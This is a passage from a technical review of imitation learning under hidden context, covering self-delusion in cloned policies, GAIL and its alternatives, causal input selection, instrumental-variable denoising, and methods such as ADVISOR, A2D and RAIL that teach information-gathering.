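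Several features of these runs make the method look better than it otherwise might. According to the published settings, the expert program supplied about 4,800 new episodes per control task and half a million in the bandit. That much new data hides compounding error, which would return if training used a fixed set of recordings. Vuorio and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the amount of data either part of the method needs.

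The imitator also generated about as many episodes as it received from the expert. That is easy in a simulator, but a real car would have to slip on ice many times before its encoder learned to recognise the signs. The contexts were also simple (a swap, a speed or a position) and never changed within an episode. The results are good evidence that the method can repair self-delusion when data are plentiful, but they are little guide to how well it would work with a few hundred human demonstrations.

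### Learning a reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses access to the environment to train the imitator on a learned reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the goal as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations, and adds that demonstrations alone do not determine a unique one. Most methods alternate between adjusting the reward function so that the expert's episodes score better than the imitator's and training the imitator by trial and error to improve its score.

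Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016, gets its reward from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the imitator's. The imitator is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

Training in the environment can prevent latching because the imitator learns from the consequences of its own choices. In the bandit, the expert's pulls succeed 55% of the time and a random learner's 35%. A policy stuck on a bad arm succeeds even less often, and a discriminator that takes the results as input can penalise it. This penalty favours policies that use their history to find the good arm, even though nobody labels that history.

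In the bounds of Swamy and colleagues, matching the expert's rewards has the same advantage as querying the expert, because only the long-run error counts. They also prove that the gap is small if the imitator and the discriminator reach an approximate equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing alone. But the theorem assumes this equilibrium, and their experiments did not test this half of the theory because they compared only cloning and DAgger.

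#### Why GAIL fell short

Vuorio and colleagues tested GAIL, which beat naive cloning in LunarLander but did worse than the variational method. In HalfCheetah and Ant, it did worse than naive cloning, even with four times as many episodes between updates as the other methods. In the bandit, it did not learn the interventional policy.

They attribute the bandit result to the form of the reward. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the imitator has no incentive to match the expert's 60/10/10/10/10 mix. Suppose the discriminator sees only whether each pull succeeded. While the imitator succeeds less often than the expert, whose rate is 55%, the discriminator rewards success, and the imitator's best response is to find the good arm and pull it every time. The imitator then succeeds 75% of the time, more often than the expert, so the discriminator starts rewarding failure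 instead. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, but each side's best response moves away from it.

This explains a failure to copy the expert's randomness, but that failure need not mean a low return, since a policy that always pulled the good arm would outperform the expert. Swamy and colleagues' theorem concerns return, while Vuorio and colleagues asked whether GAIL reproduced the expert's behaviour, which is a stricter test.

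The control tasks need another explanation, and the discriminator's input may be part of it. Vuorio and colleagues found that GAIL worked better in these tasks when the discriminator received only the next state, not the previous state or the action. The theorem, however, assumes scores that can depend on the whole history. In HalfCheetah, a single state doesn't reveal whether the signal has been "too slow" for the past hundred steps. A runner that is too slow half the time and too fast the other half can therefore produce a plausible mix of signals across many episodes. The runs are therefore stronger evidence against this version of GAIL than against reward matching in general.

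#### Inverse reinforcement learning without a discriminator

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports a similar weakness in GAIL on long tasks and tests replacements. Simulated robots had to cross mazes in changing wind or earth tremors. One sensor gave misleading readings when the wind or tremors changed, and the causal versions of each method used a diagram of the system to exclude that sensor.

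| Success rate | Expert | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 88% | 74% | 91% | 84% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 56% | 7% | 45% | 59% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 34% | 0% | 25% | 19% |

An imitator trained with GAIL has to get through most of the maze before it can learn anything about the end from the discriminator. SQIL replaces the discriminator with fixed rewards, 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every imitator transition, and learns long-term values from both sets of transitions. IQ-Learn learns values directly and derives from them a reward that fits the expert's behaviour.

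These results make SQIL and IQ-Learn better candidates than GAIL for matching rewards under hidden context, but they don't yet show that either one prevents self-delusion. The robots' main difficulty was a misleading sensor, and the four-legged robot's expert had private knowledge of the robot's orientation, which changes as the robot moves. Excluding the sensor also required a correct causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues note that the fault did not appear during training, only when the wind or tremors changed.

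### Later relatives of the variational method

Independent tests of the complete method are hard to find. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also uses LunarLander, HalfCheetah and Ant, but does not include the complete method among its baselines. The 2025 and 2026 papers on hidden dynamics mentioned above use the same kind of encoder but do not clone an expert. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, for instance, samples values of z and trains its policy inside the learned dynamics model.

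The most closely related method that also uses imitation is SCOUT (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*). Its policy and dynamics model share one belief vector. After each attempt, SCOUT compares the predicted outcome with the real one and adjusts the vector with a few steps of gradient descent, leaving all network weights unchanged. For example, if a robot lifts an uneven bar and it tilts left, SCOUT shifts its estimate of the bar's centre of mass to the left, and the robot grips further left on the next attempt. An encoder that processes the history in one pass has no comparable way to correct its belief by checking it against outcomes.

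In addition to recordings and an environment, SCOUT needs the correct actions for training, which come from a simulator that has access to the hidden property. In a test with doors that look alike but open in different ways, SCOUT succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy that processed its history in one pass and 61% for one that did not adapt. SCOUT's advantage over the history-based policy was smaller on five other tasks. For example, SCOUT took 2.8 attempts to pick up an uneven bar, while the history-based policy took 3.4.

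Li and colleagues attribute the large gap on doors to histories of up to 20 steps, which are hard to summarise in one pass. Self-delusion is a less likely cause, because the training histories included many random actions. But they also included correct actions chosen with knowledge of the hidden property. Since the imitation loss also trains SCOUT's dynamics model, the belief update could in principle learn to treat those actions as clues to that property.

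SCOUT also worked on a real robot after training only in simulation. Over ten trials each, pushing a bar with its centre of mass on the left took an average of 2.9 attempts with adaptation and 6.1 without. SCOUT's beliefs generalised only partly to new contexts. When Li and colleagues left two of five ranges of the bar's centre of mass out of training, picking up a bar from those ranges took 4.6 attempts, about twice as many as for the ranges used in training. A trainer should therefore vary the context widely during exploration and test the encoder on values left out of training.

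All these methods need access to the environment or a simulator of it. Shao and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many domains to query an expert, and they developed a method that uses only a fixed set of demonstrations, without expert queries or a simulator.

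## Training from recorded demonstrations alone

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert to label the learner's own histories. Ortega and colleagues explain why copying this scheme with recordings alone fails, however many recordings there are. The copy would use the recorded actions as labels, let the learner choose its own actions, and look up what happened next in the data. The methods that work from recordings all make an extra assumption about either how varied the recordings are or what caused the expert's actions.

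### Why one recording cannot continue another

Suppose there are two levers, left and right, and in each episode either is equally likely to be the good one. The good lever gives a reward 75% of the time, and the other gives one 25% of the time. The expert knows which is good and pulls it 80% of the time.

The training program picks a recording in which the expert first pulled left. It uses "left" as the label for the first step, and the learner then samples "right". To continue, the program needs the reward that the right lever would have given in this episode, but the expert never pulled it at that step. The obvious substitute is another recording in which the expert first pulled right.

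That recording probably comes from the other context. When the expert pulls the left lever first, the left lever is the good one with probability 80%, so pulling the right lever in the same episode would have paid 35% of the time. In recordings that begin with a pull of the right lever, the right lever is usually the good one, and the first pull pays 65% of the time.

The labels after the borrowed pull are also wrong. Suppose that pull fails. In recordings that begin with a failed pull on the right, the expert pulls right again 54% of the time, whereas the interventional policy would do so with probability 35%. Behaviour cloning on histories would also learn the 54%, so splicing recordings together reproduces the observational policy. Borrowing only the result and keeping the original recording's labels doesn't help, because a result from a different episode carries no information about the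 context behind those labels.

All these percentages assume unlimited data. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden context determines how often each sequence occurs. They conclude that the learner needs hypotheses about the hidden variable, but in 2021 they did not know how to build these into their training scheme.

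As in the prize-or-frog problem, recordings of a single choice cannot show whether the expert knew anything. Someone choosing at random between two levers that always have a 65% chance of winning would produce the same first pulls.

Longer recordings can separate the two explanations. Over hundreds of pulls in one episode, the expert clearly favours one lever, and that lever gives a reward three times as often as the other.

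### When each recording is long enough to stand alone

Vuorio and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that θ stays fixed within each recording and that every action recurs infinitely often in every state. The same recording then contains the missing continuation, since the expert will later pull the other lever in the same context.

The trainer estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy separately for each recording i by counting, and treats each recording as one hypothesis about the context:

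```
Counts from recording i:    p̂_i(s′ | s, a)   and   π̂_i(a | s)

Belief in hypothesis i:     b(i | h_t)  ∝  Π_k  p̂_i(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k)

Policy:                     π̂(a | h_t)  =  Σ_i  b(i | h_t) · π̂_i(a | s_t)
```

For example, a dataset might contain two recordings of 1,000 pulls each. In recording A, the expert pulled left 800 times and was paid 600 times, and pulled right 200 times and was paid 50 times. Recording B has the same counts with left and right swapped. The learner now pulls right and fails. That failure has probability 0.75 under A's counts and 0.25 under B's, so the learner assigns 75% probability to A and 25% to B. Under the interventional policy, the chance of pulling right again is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%.

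The proof has two steps. First, θ never changes within a recording and every state and action keeps recurring, so the counts converge to the true dynamics and expert policy for that context. Second, the contexts of the recordings follow p(θ), so weighting every recording equally amounts to using p(θ) as the prior. With both substitutions, the estimated policy equals π_int. It uses the expert's action frequencies only in the last line, to determine what to do, and never to compute the belief.

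Real recordings fall well short of the assumption. In the five-armed bandit, a recording of 100 pulls contains about ten pulls of each wrong arm, and an estimate of a 25% success rate from ten pulls is typically off by 14 percentage points. An expert who always pulled the good arm would leave no data on the others. A more consistent expert therefore both strengthens the false evidence in a cloned policy and removes the data needed to correct it. Recurrence is also impossible in many tasks. For example, a car that has reached its destination or crashed doesn't go back and try the road again.

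### Pooling recordings with a learned model

Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every recording as its own hypothesis is also impractical. They propose fitting a single model with a latent vector z that stands in for the context, as in their method for imitators that have access to an environment.

Such a model can pool data across recordings. In the earlier driving example, 35% of icy trips contain no fast driving, but 10,000 recorded stretches would include about 200 fast ones on ice, enough to estimate how often the wheels slip to within a few percentage points. If the model can work out which trips share a context, it could in principle succeed with recordings that each cover only part of what the theorem requires.

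The offline algorithm trains two encoders:

1. The first encoder reads a complete recording, including the expert's actions, and infers z. A decoder learns to predict the next states from z, and a policy learns to predict the expert's actions from z.
2. The program draws a new z from the prior and lets a policy that cannot see z act inside the learned dynamics. This produces a synthetic episode.
3. The second encoder learns to infer z step by step from synthetic episodes.
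4. The deployed imitator uses the policy and the second encoder.

The objective for the first step rewards both kinds of prediction and penalizes moving z away from its prior:

```
Σ_t  E[ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, z)  +  log π(a_t | s_t, z) ]  −  λ · KL( q(z | recording) ‖ p(z) )
```

Only the first encoder may treat actions as evidence about θ. The second is trained on episodes in which a policy without access to θ chose every action, so its training provides no basis for doing the same.

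Vuorio and colleagues assume that the dynamics determine how the expert behaves. This rules out, for example, two drivers on identical roads with different destinations. The first encoder could distinguish those drivers by their turns, but the deployed car would have no way to infer from its own experience which one to imitate.

The learned dynamics are probably the weakest part because they have to be right about actions that the expert avoided in each context. If no recorded driver went fast on ice, the decoder has to extrapolate, and it may generalize from dry roads, where fast cars rarely slip. Fast cars would then rarely slip in the synthetic icy drives either. The second encoder would learn that a slip at speed is no sign of ice, so the deployed car would not slow down after slipping.

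Vuorio and colleagues use the version with access to an environment in all their main experiments, and describe the offline version as a harder learning problem in practice. The theorem shows that recordings can contain enough information, but there is little evidence that the algorithm extracts it from datasets of a realistic size.

### Using a causal diagram to choose the inputs

Another approach uses causal knowledge instead of extra data. Someone who understands the system draws a diagram of what causes what, including the hidden variables. The diagram determines whether an imitator can match the expert's results using the inputs it has, and which of those inputs it should use. If a match is possible, the expert's performance is called imitable. Zhang and colleagues introduced a test of imitability for single decisions in 2020, and Kumor and colleagues extended it to sequences of decisions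 in 2021.

Tagor and colleagues illustrate the test with a four-legged "ant" robot that has to cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on the robot's orientation and the wind. Neither the expert nor the imitator observes the wind, which also makes the goal harder to reach.

The compass looks useful, since it helps to predict the expert's turns. But orientation and wind, which are otherwise unrelated, become linked once the reading is known. If the compass points east, a robot facing north must be in a strong wind, while a robot facing east need not be. A policy that uses the compass therefore picks up a connection between turning and wind:

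```
outcome  ←  wind  →  compass  ←  orientation  →  action
```

In the causal graph, the compass is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. A collider blocks the path it lies on until someone conditions on it, so leaving the compass out of the policy's input keeps that path blocked.

The sequential π-backdoor criterion generalises this check. The trainer proposes a set of inputs for each action and then examines the actions one at a time:

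1. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action, so that any remaining connection with the outcome is not an effect of the action.
2. For each later action, replace the arrows leading into it with arrows from its own proposed inputs, because the imitator will be choosing those actions.
3. Check that the proposed inputs block every remaining path between the action and the outcome.

An action that cannot affect the outcome passes automatically. If all actions pass, an imitator that copies the expert's action frequencies given those inputs will match the expert's average result.

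#### A junction in the wind

Tagor and colleagues work through a small example in which every probability is known. A robot at a junction can take either of two routes to its goal. The sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time, and the exposed route succeeds only in calm weather. The wind blows in 25% of the recorded episodes, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert therefore takes whichever route the robot is facing, which is the sheltered one in two thirds of episodes. The compass shows the route the robot is facing when the air is calm and the other route when the wind blows.

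Now the wind picks up and blows 75% of the time.

| Policy | Success with 25% wind | Success with 75% wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Ignores the compass, copies the expert's mix of routes | 75% | 58% |
| Ignores the compass, always takes the expert's commoner route | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the compass, the best predictor of the expert | 69% | 40% |

When the wind blows, the compass usually directs the robot to the exposed route, which then never succeeds. In the recorded conditions, relying on the compass lowers the success rate by only six percentage points, which a trainer could easily mistake for noise.

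Tagor and colleagues also prove that reweighting the data does not help. Many methods for robust imitation give more weight to rare or difficult observations during training. But following the compass already predicts the expert's action best for each combination of goal side and compass reading, so it remains the best policy however those combinations are weighted. The same reasoning applies to self-delusion. The expert repeats the pull in 26.7% of the bandit recordings that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, and giving all those recordings more or less weight does not change that figure.

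#### Why the criterion does not solve the ice problem

In the junction example, the expert's private knowledge does not affect whether a route succeeds. But ice affects both the driver's speed and the chance of a crash, so the diagram contains the path "speed ← ice → crash". The ice is the only variable between speed and crash, and the imitator cannot observe it, so no choice of inputs blocks the path and the problem fails the criterion.

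This answer is correct for the question the criterion addresses, because an imitator that starts a trip without the forecast cannot be sure of matching a driver who has heard it. The interventional policy aims only to approach the expert's behaviour as evidence accumulates.

Even the ant maze does not fully satisfy the criterion, because orientation affects where the robot goes next. Tagor and colleagues argue that the robot's position, joint angles and velocities still contain enough information to approximate the expert.

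Tagor and colleagues also had to simplify the calculation because finding the inputs for an episode of 2,000 steps took more than four hours. They solve a short version of the problem and reuse the answer at every step. Their proof that this is valid assumes that the causal structure repeats and that any hidden variable's influence stays within a window of a few steps. A context that lasts the whole episode violates the second assumption, and they list persistent hidden goals and slowly drifting dynamics as cases their method does not cover.

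#### What happened in the mazes

When the wind changed after training, cloning with the compass never reached the goal in either ant maze. Causal cloning, which leaves the compass out, succeeded 78% of the time in the medium maze and 40% in the large one.

Causal cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze and 71.2% in the large one, but only 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. Causal GAIL declined even faster. Longer episodes may explain the decline, since successful ones lasted roughly 300, 700 and more than 1,000 steps in the three tasks, but the humanoid is also harder to control.

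Tagor and colleagues attribute causal cloning's decline to compounding error. In the large maze, the robot followed the expert's route for a while, drifted off it, and could not recover. Choosing the right inputs had removed the misleading compass, but the robot still had no demonstrations of how to get back on course.

Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn performed better, averaging about 90% of the expert's success rate over four tasks. Both train by interacting with the environment, so someone who has only recordings cannot use them. Causal cloning is the only causal method tested that works offline, so its results are the relevant ones here.

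The harm from a misleading sensor depends on how misleading it is. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance of the compass to 15% of its full strength, cloning with the compass succeeded in 48% of episodes in the medium ant maze, compared with 81% for causal cloning. At that level of disturbance, the methods that practise in the environment lost much less by keeping the compass, and GAIL did slightly better with it. Choosing inputs carefully matters more for an offline learner, because it never practises recovering from the errors that misleading inputs cause.

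If the diagram omits an arrow from a hidden variable to the expert's action, an input can satisfy the criterion and still mislead the policy.

### Noise that the expert cannot see

The methods described so far assume that the recorded actions are the ones the expert intended. Shao and colleagues drop that assumption because the recorded actions may contain disturbances unknown to the expert, like the operating costs in their airline example. They allow both these disturbances and the expert's private knowledge to change during an episode.

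A disturbance is harmful when it affects both the state and the recorded action. Suppose a drone's pilot steers back by half of any sideways drift. A gust adds to the drift and pushes the recorded steering in the same direction by the same amount. If gusts account for half of the drift on average, the two effects cancel. For a drift of two metres, the pilot intends a correction of one metre, but gusts contribute an average of one metre in the opposite direction, so the average recorded steering is zero and a cloned policy would learn never to correct its course.

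The remedy comes from economics, and Shao (2025) explains it with airline tickets in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a naive learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel prices also change ticket prices, but they don't otherwise affect how many people want to fly. Changes in ticket prices caused by fuel therefore show how customers respond to price. A variable like the fuel price is called an instrument. It must be related to the input of interest, be unrelated to the hidden disturbance, and affect the result only through that input.

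Shao and colleagues use the older part of the history as their instrument. They assume that disturbances more than k steps apart are independent and that each disturbance adds to the expert's intended action. The flight before the current gust can then predict the drone's drift but not the gust. Over many cases where the earlier flight predicts a drift of two metres, the gusts average out to zero and the average recorded steering is one metre back, which matches the pilot's true rule.

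Writing θ_t for the expert's private knowledge at step t, the argument is:

```
Recorded action:        a_t  =  π_E(s_t, θ_t)  +  noise_t

Cloning on histories:   E[a_t | h_t]  =  E[π_E(s_t, θ_t) | h_t]  +  E[noise_t | h_t]

With an instrument:     find π such that   E[ a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k} ]  =  0
```

The second line contains the error because the recent history includes effects of the current noise and so helps to predict it. The third line averages over everything that could follow the older history h_{t−k}, which is independent of the current noise. The DML-IL algorithm first fits a model that continues an older history for k steps, then trains the policy on these generated continuations instead of the recorded ones.

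With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closest to the expert in a ticket-pricing simulation and three simulated robot tasks. At ticket pricing, cloning did little better than a random policy, with or without a history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's private knowledge did better than cloning but worse than DML-IL. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer, because an older history predicts the present less well. At k = 20 in the pricing task, DML-IL did about as well as the method that ignored the expert's knowledge.

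#### The false evidence remains

Shao and colleagues correctly present a fixed hidden context as a special case of their framework, but DML-IL does not learn the interventional policy. Its target is E[π_E(s_t, θ_t) | h_t], the expert's intended action averaged over θ_t given the history. This is the observational policy with the noise removed, because the history contains past actions and the average is over histories that the expert produced. Without noise, the error term in the second line disappears and the target becomes that of ordinary cloning on histories, with the same self-delusion problem.

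Their bound on the imitation gap, T²(cεν + 2δ) for an episode of length T, does not rule this failure out. The first term is the learning error ε multiplied by constants for the effect of the noise (c) and the weakness of the instrument (ν). In the second term, δ measures how far the expert's histories are from revealing θ_t. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T = 500, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap whenever δ is above 0.001. It is therefore informative only when the history reveals the context almost perfectly, in which case little of the context is hidden from the imitator.

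The experiments do not resolve this question either, because they include no imitator that follows the interventional policy. DML-IL's success is good evidence that removing the noise matters, but not that a policy trained this way would stop treating its own actions as the expert's.

The assumptions also limit where the method applies. The trainer must supply k or an upper limit for it, and Shao and colleagues say that the trainer generally cannot confirm the value from the data, although independence tests can expose some bad choices. No k works for a steady wind that lasts the entire flight. Shao and colleagues also warn against using the method in healthcare, where disturbances often do not simply add to the action.

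### When the contexts or the sensors change

Recordings may also come from a different mix of contexts than the imitator will meet. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues studied this problem in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent sees the context when it acts, although the recordings omit it, and can practise in the environment without rewards.

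They prove that an agent trained only on recorded demonstrations can fail completely if the context affects only the rewards. Suppose the expert turns left in 70% of the recordings. The expert may turn left in context 1 and right in context 2, with 70% of the recordings coming from context 1. Or the expert may do the reverse, with only 30% coming from context 1. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and an agent that adopts the wrong one takes the worse turn in every episode.

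If the rewards do not depend on the hidden context, and the recordings include every context the agent will meet, any policy that reproduces the expert's overall frequencies of states and actions is optimal.

If the mix of contexts changes at deployment, an imitator that never sees θ starts from the wrong prior. Suppose half of all trips are icy where the car is deployed, compared with 20% in the recordings. After one slip at speed, the interventional belief in ice is 71%, when it should be 91%. After two slips it is 96%, when it should be 99%. Evidence gradually corrects the mistake as long as the context affects what the imitator observes. A trainer who knows the new proportions can also put them into the prior, if the method keeps an explicit belief about the context.

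Sensors can also change. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a policy trained on one hospital's records and used in another, where the instruments are calibrated differently. The clinicians respond to a patient's underlying condition, but the records contain only noisy measurements of it. The paper's method, CausIL, uses these measurements as proxies for the condition, from which it can reconstruct how the condition influenced the clinicians' decisions.

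In each observed state, the resulting policy takes the action that the expert would choose most often across the whole population, without inferring the individual patient's hidden condition. A change in calibration therefore does not affect it, but it loses the benefit of learning during an episode. In the driving example, where drivers go slowly on 26% of stretches overall, it would always drive fast, even after the wheels had slipped several times.

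### Inferring the context or leaving an input out

Vuorio and colleagues want the imitator to collect as much evidence of hidden variables as possible, while causal cloning and CausIL withhold some of it from the policy. Which approach is right depends mainly on whether the hidden variable lasts long enough for evidence to accumulate and whether it changes what the imitator should do.

| Hidden variable | Treatment | What the trainer needs |
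|---|---|---|
| Lasts all episode, known to the expert, changes the right action (ice) | Infer it from the effects of actions | Long, varied recordings, or a record of θ made afterwards |
| Distorts a sensor in ways that may change (wind on a compass) | Leave the sensor out | A correct causal diagram |
| Briefly disturbs the recorded actions, unknown to the expert (gusts) | Use older history as an instrument | Additive noise that fades within a known number of steps |
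| Known only through measurements whose errors differ between sites | Average over it | Measurements that can serve as proxies |

Leaving past actions out of the imitator's inputs does not cure self-delusion, even though those actions are the source of the false evidence. The imitator needs them to interpret their results, and no choice of inputs can keep them for that purpose while excluding them as evidence of what the expert knew. In the five-armed bandit, an imitator that saw only successes and failures, without the arms that produced them, could never find the good arm. In driving, deleting past actions may achieve very little, because most of what the driver did can be inferred from the car's speed, which is part of its state.

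A single project may need both treatments. For example, a delivery robot could infer the floor's grip from its own wheel slips while ignoring a compass that nearby machinery disturbs. The causal diagram would show that the compass is unsafe to use, and a model of the dynamics would account for the floor's grip. Tagor and colleagues suggest a similar combination for hidden variables that persist, using the diagram to select the inputs and a learned memory to summarise them, but they have not tested it.

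Before trying any of these methods, a trainer should check whether θ can be filled in after the fact. Vuorio and colleagues note that the interventional policy follows directly from the data once the hidden variable is observed. Matching old trips with weather archives would show how often roads are icy, how often cars slip at each speed on icy and dry roads, and how drivers behave in each case, which are all the quantities in the formula for π_int. The deployed car still would not need the forecast, because it would estimate the chance of ice from its own slips. Some of the recorded trips would have to include fast driving on ice, but nobody would have to guess at the hidden variable or draw it on a diagram.

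## When the expert never shows how to find things out

The interventional policy corrects the learner's belief about the hidden context, but it still copies an expert who already knows that context. The expert has no reason to gather information about it, so the demonstrations contain no examples of doing so for the learner to copy.

### Two doors and a sign

Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and the episode ends when someone opens a door. A sign shows which door is right, but reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert already knows the right door, so it opens it immediately and earns 1. A learner that reads the sign first earns 0.9. The interventional policy never reads the sign. It opens each door half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

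The imitation gap is therefore 0.5. Only 0.1 of that is unavoidable, because the learner doesn't know where the prize is, and the other 0.4 comes from copying an expert who does.

The proof takes one line, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values in it:

```
π_int(a | h)  =  Σ_θ  b_int(θ | h) · π_E(a | s, θ)   ≤   max_θ  π_E(a | s, θ)
```

The learner takes an action no more often than the expert does in the context where the expert takes it most. So if the expert never takes an action in any context, neither does the learner. An optimal informed expert never reads the sign, because reading it does not move the prize and lowers the expert's reward from 1 to 0.9.

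The inequality holds for any belief, so it also applies to the observational policy, and more demonstrations do not help. If the expert reads the sign by mistake in 1% of episodes, the interventional policy also reads it in 1% of its episodes and earns 0.504.

The learner can still learn to use the sign. Suppose the training histories come from an exploring policy that can't see the hidden context but sometimes reads the sign. After those readings, the expert's labels always agree with the sign, so the learner learns to follow it. The learner would open the right door if someone else read the sign aloud, but it would not go and read the sign itself.

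The loss is small when wrong guesses do little harm and provide information. If the prize stays in place over several attempts, opening the wrong door helps locate it. ASTEROID, from Poddar and colleagues, relies on this kind of search. With two doors, the total loss from skipping the sign is then 0.4, however many attempts follow. With ten doors, the learner fails 4.5 times on average before it finds the prize, and reading the sign would prevent all of those failures.

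The same inequality rules out cautious actions. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, one of three unlocked doors gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. A fourth door always gives 1, but opening it requires a ten-digit code that is the same in every episode. The expert never opens the fourth door because it knows which door gives 2. An imitator therefore picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and gets an average reward of −0.67, when it could have learned the code and received 1.

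### Letting rewards take over where imitation fails

ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose, changes the learner's objective. It combines an imitation loss with a reinforcement-learning loss, and the weight on each depends on the situation:

```
loss(s)  =  w(s) · (imitation loss)  +  (1 − w(s)) · (reinforcement-learning loss)

w(s)     =  exp( −α · KL( π_E(s) ‖ π_aux(s) ) )
```

Here π_aux is an auxiliary policy that receives the learner's inputs and trains only by imitation. It estimates how well any policy with those inputs could predict the expert. The constant α controls how quickly the weight on imitation falls as prediction gets worse. Weihs and colleagues tried values from 4 to 32.

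Before the learner reads the sign, the auxiliary policy gives each door a probability of one half. The KL term is then ln 2, so with α = 4 the weight on imitation is 1/16, or about 6%, and rewards almost entirely determine what the learner does first. After the learner reads the sign, the auxiliary policy can predict the expert perfectly, so the weight rises to 1 and imitation teaches the learner which door to open. The learner still has to try reading the sign by chance, but imitation soon ensures that reading it leads to reward.

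The closest test to this example used grids that the learner had to cross in the dark. A switch turned on the lights, but the expert, a shortest-path program with the whole map, never used the switch. On a 15 × 15 grid with seven rivers of deadly lava, ADVISOR-based methods scored 0.80 out of 1, while imitation, reinforcement learning and existing combinations of the two all scored 0. On a larger grid with harmless walls instead of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.45 and the others at most 0.11.

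When the lights were always on, plain imitation scored 0.88 with lava and 0.96 with walls, close to ADVISOR's 0.96 and 0.97. Most of ADVISOR's advantage in the dark therefore came from learning to press the switch.

On the four-door problem, ADVISOR reached the best possible score of 1, compared with 0 for reinforcement learning and −0.59 for imitation. The expert never chooses the locked door, and trial and error alone would rarely find its code among the 59,049 possible combinations. Once the learner chooses that door, however, the expert's labels presumably supply the code.

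Results in simulated homes were more mixed. When the robot had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of episodes, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When it had to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR succeeded in 23% of episodes after a tenth of the training, compared with 11% for reinforcement learning. By the end of training, ADVISOR was slightly behind, with 30% to reinforcement learning's 32%.

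One weakness is that the weight depends on how predictable the expert is but not on the penalty for a wrong guess. Suppose the prize is behind the left door in nine episodes out of ten, and opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 5. Always going left earns 0.4 on average, while reading the sign earns 0.9. But the auxiliary policy predicts "left" with probability 0.9, so with α = 4, the weight on imitation is 0.9⁴, or 66%, when the prize is on the left. When it is on the right, the weight is only 0.01%, so that label has almost no effect. Imitation therefore trains the learner to go left without reading the sign.

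With α = 32, the weight in the common case falls to 3%. A trainer should therefore tune α carefully when the hidden fact is rare but dangerous, such as ice. Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that the weight can differ between states that look the same to the learner, and suggest averaging over such states.

ADVISOR needs a reward, an environment to practise in, and an expert that can label the learner's states, although one variant uses recorded demonstrations instead of labels. ADVISOR doesn't change the expert, so the expert can be a fixed program.

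### Training a teacher that the learner can copy

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, change the expert instead. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) Their method, A2D, trains the expert and the learner together. The learner imitates the expert much as in DAgger, while updates to the expert aim to raise the reward the learner earns by imitating it.

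In the sign example, the imitator gets 0.5 if its expert goes straight to the prize and 0.9 if its expert reads the sign first. A2D's updates therefore favour reading the sign, although the expert learns nothing from it.

Warrington and colleagues report that A2D outperformed both imitation of a fixed expert and direct reinforcement learning. Their two main experiments used a gridworld and an autonomous-vehicle task. The method needs a reward, and *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that it also needs a differentiable expert that trains from scratch alongside the learner. That rules out human experts and fixed programs. Weihs and colleagues could not use A2D because many of their experts were shortest-path planners.

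*RAIL* restricts the information that reaches the teacher's policy. Two encoders turn the teacher's and the student's observations of the same moment into vectors. One loss brings the two vectors for each moment together and pushes vectors from different moments apart, so the vectors mostly keep what both observations contain. A second loss aligns each pair more closely, and a third keeps encoder updates from disrupting the policy. The policy learns by reinforcement learning from the teacher's vectors and receives the student's vectors at deployment.

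The policy's rewards must not update the encoders. Otherwise the encoders learn to pass on information that helps the teacher but is missing from the student's observations.

This was tested on several tasks. In Corners, the target is one of the four corners of a 9 × 9 grid, and only the teacher sees which. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell, but the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to see the others. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task.

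| Student's success rate | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalising the teacher for actions the student cannot match | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning from the student's observations | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

TunnelVision most resembles the sign problem, because turning to look earns no reward by itself and a teacher that sees every neighbouring cell never needs to do it. When rewards updated the encoders, the teacher's success rate stayed at 99% but the student's fell to 18%.

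In Corners, a small network trained to guess the target from the teacher's vectors at the start of an episode was right 25.4% of the time. Chance is 25%, so the teacher's policy had to search. Going straight to the target takes four moves, while visiting the corners in turn takes 16 on average and up to 28. The success rates don't reflect this difference because both count as successes under the 60-move limit.

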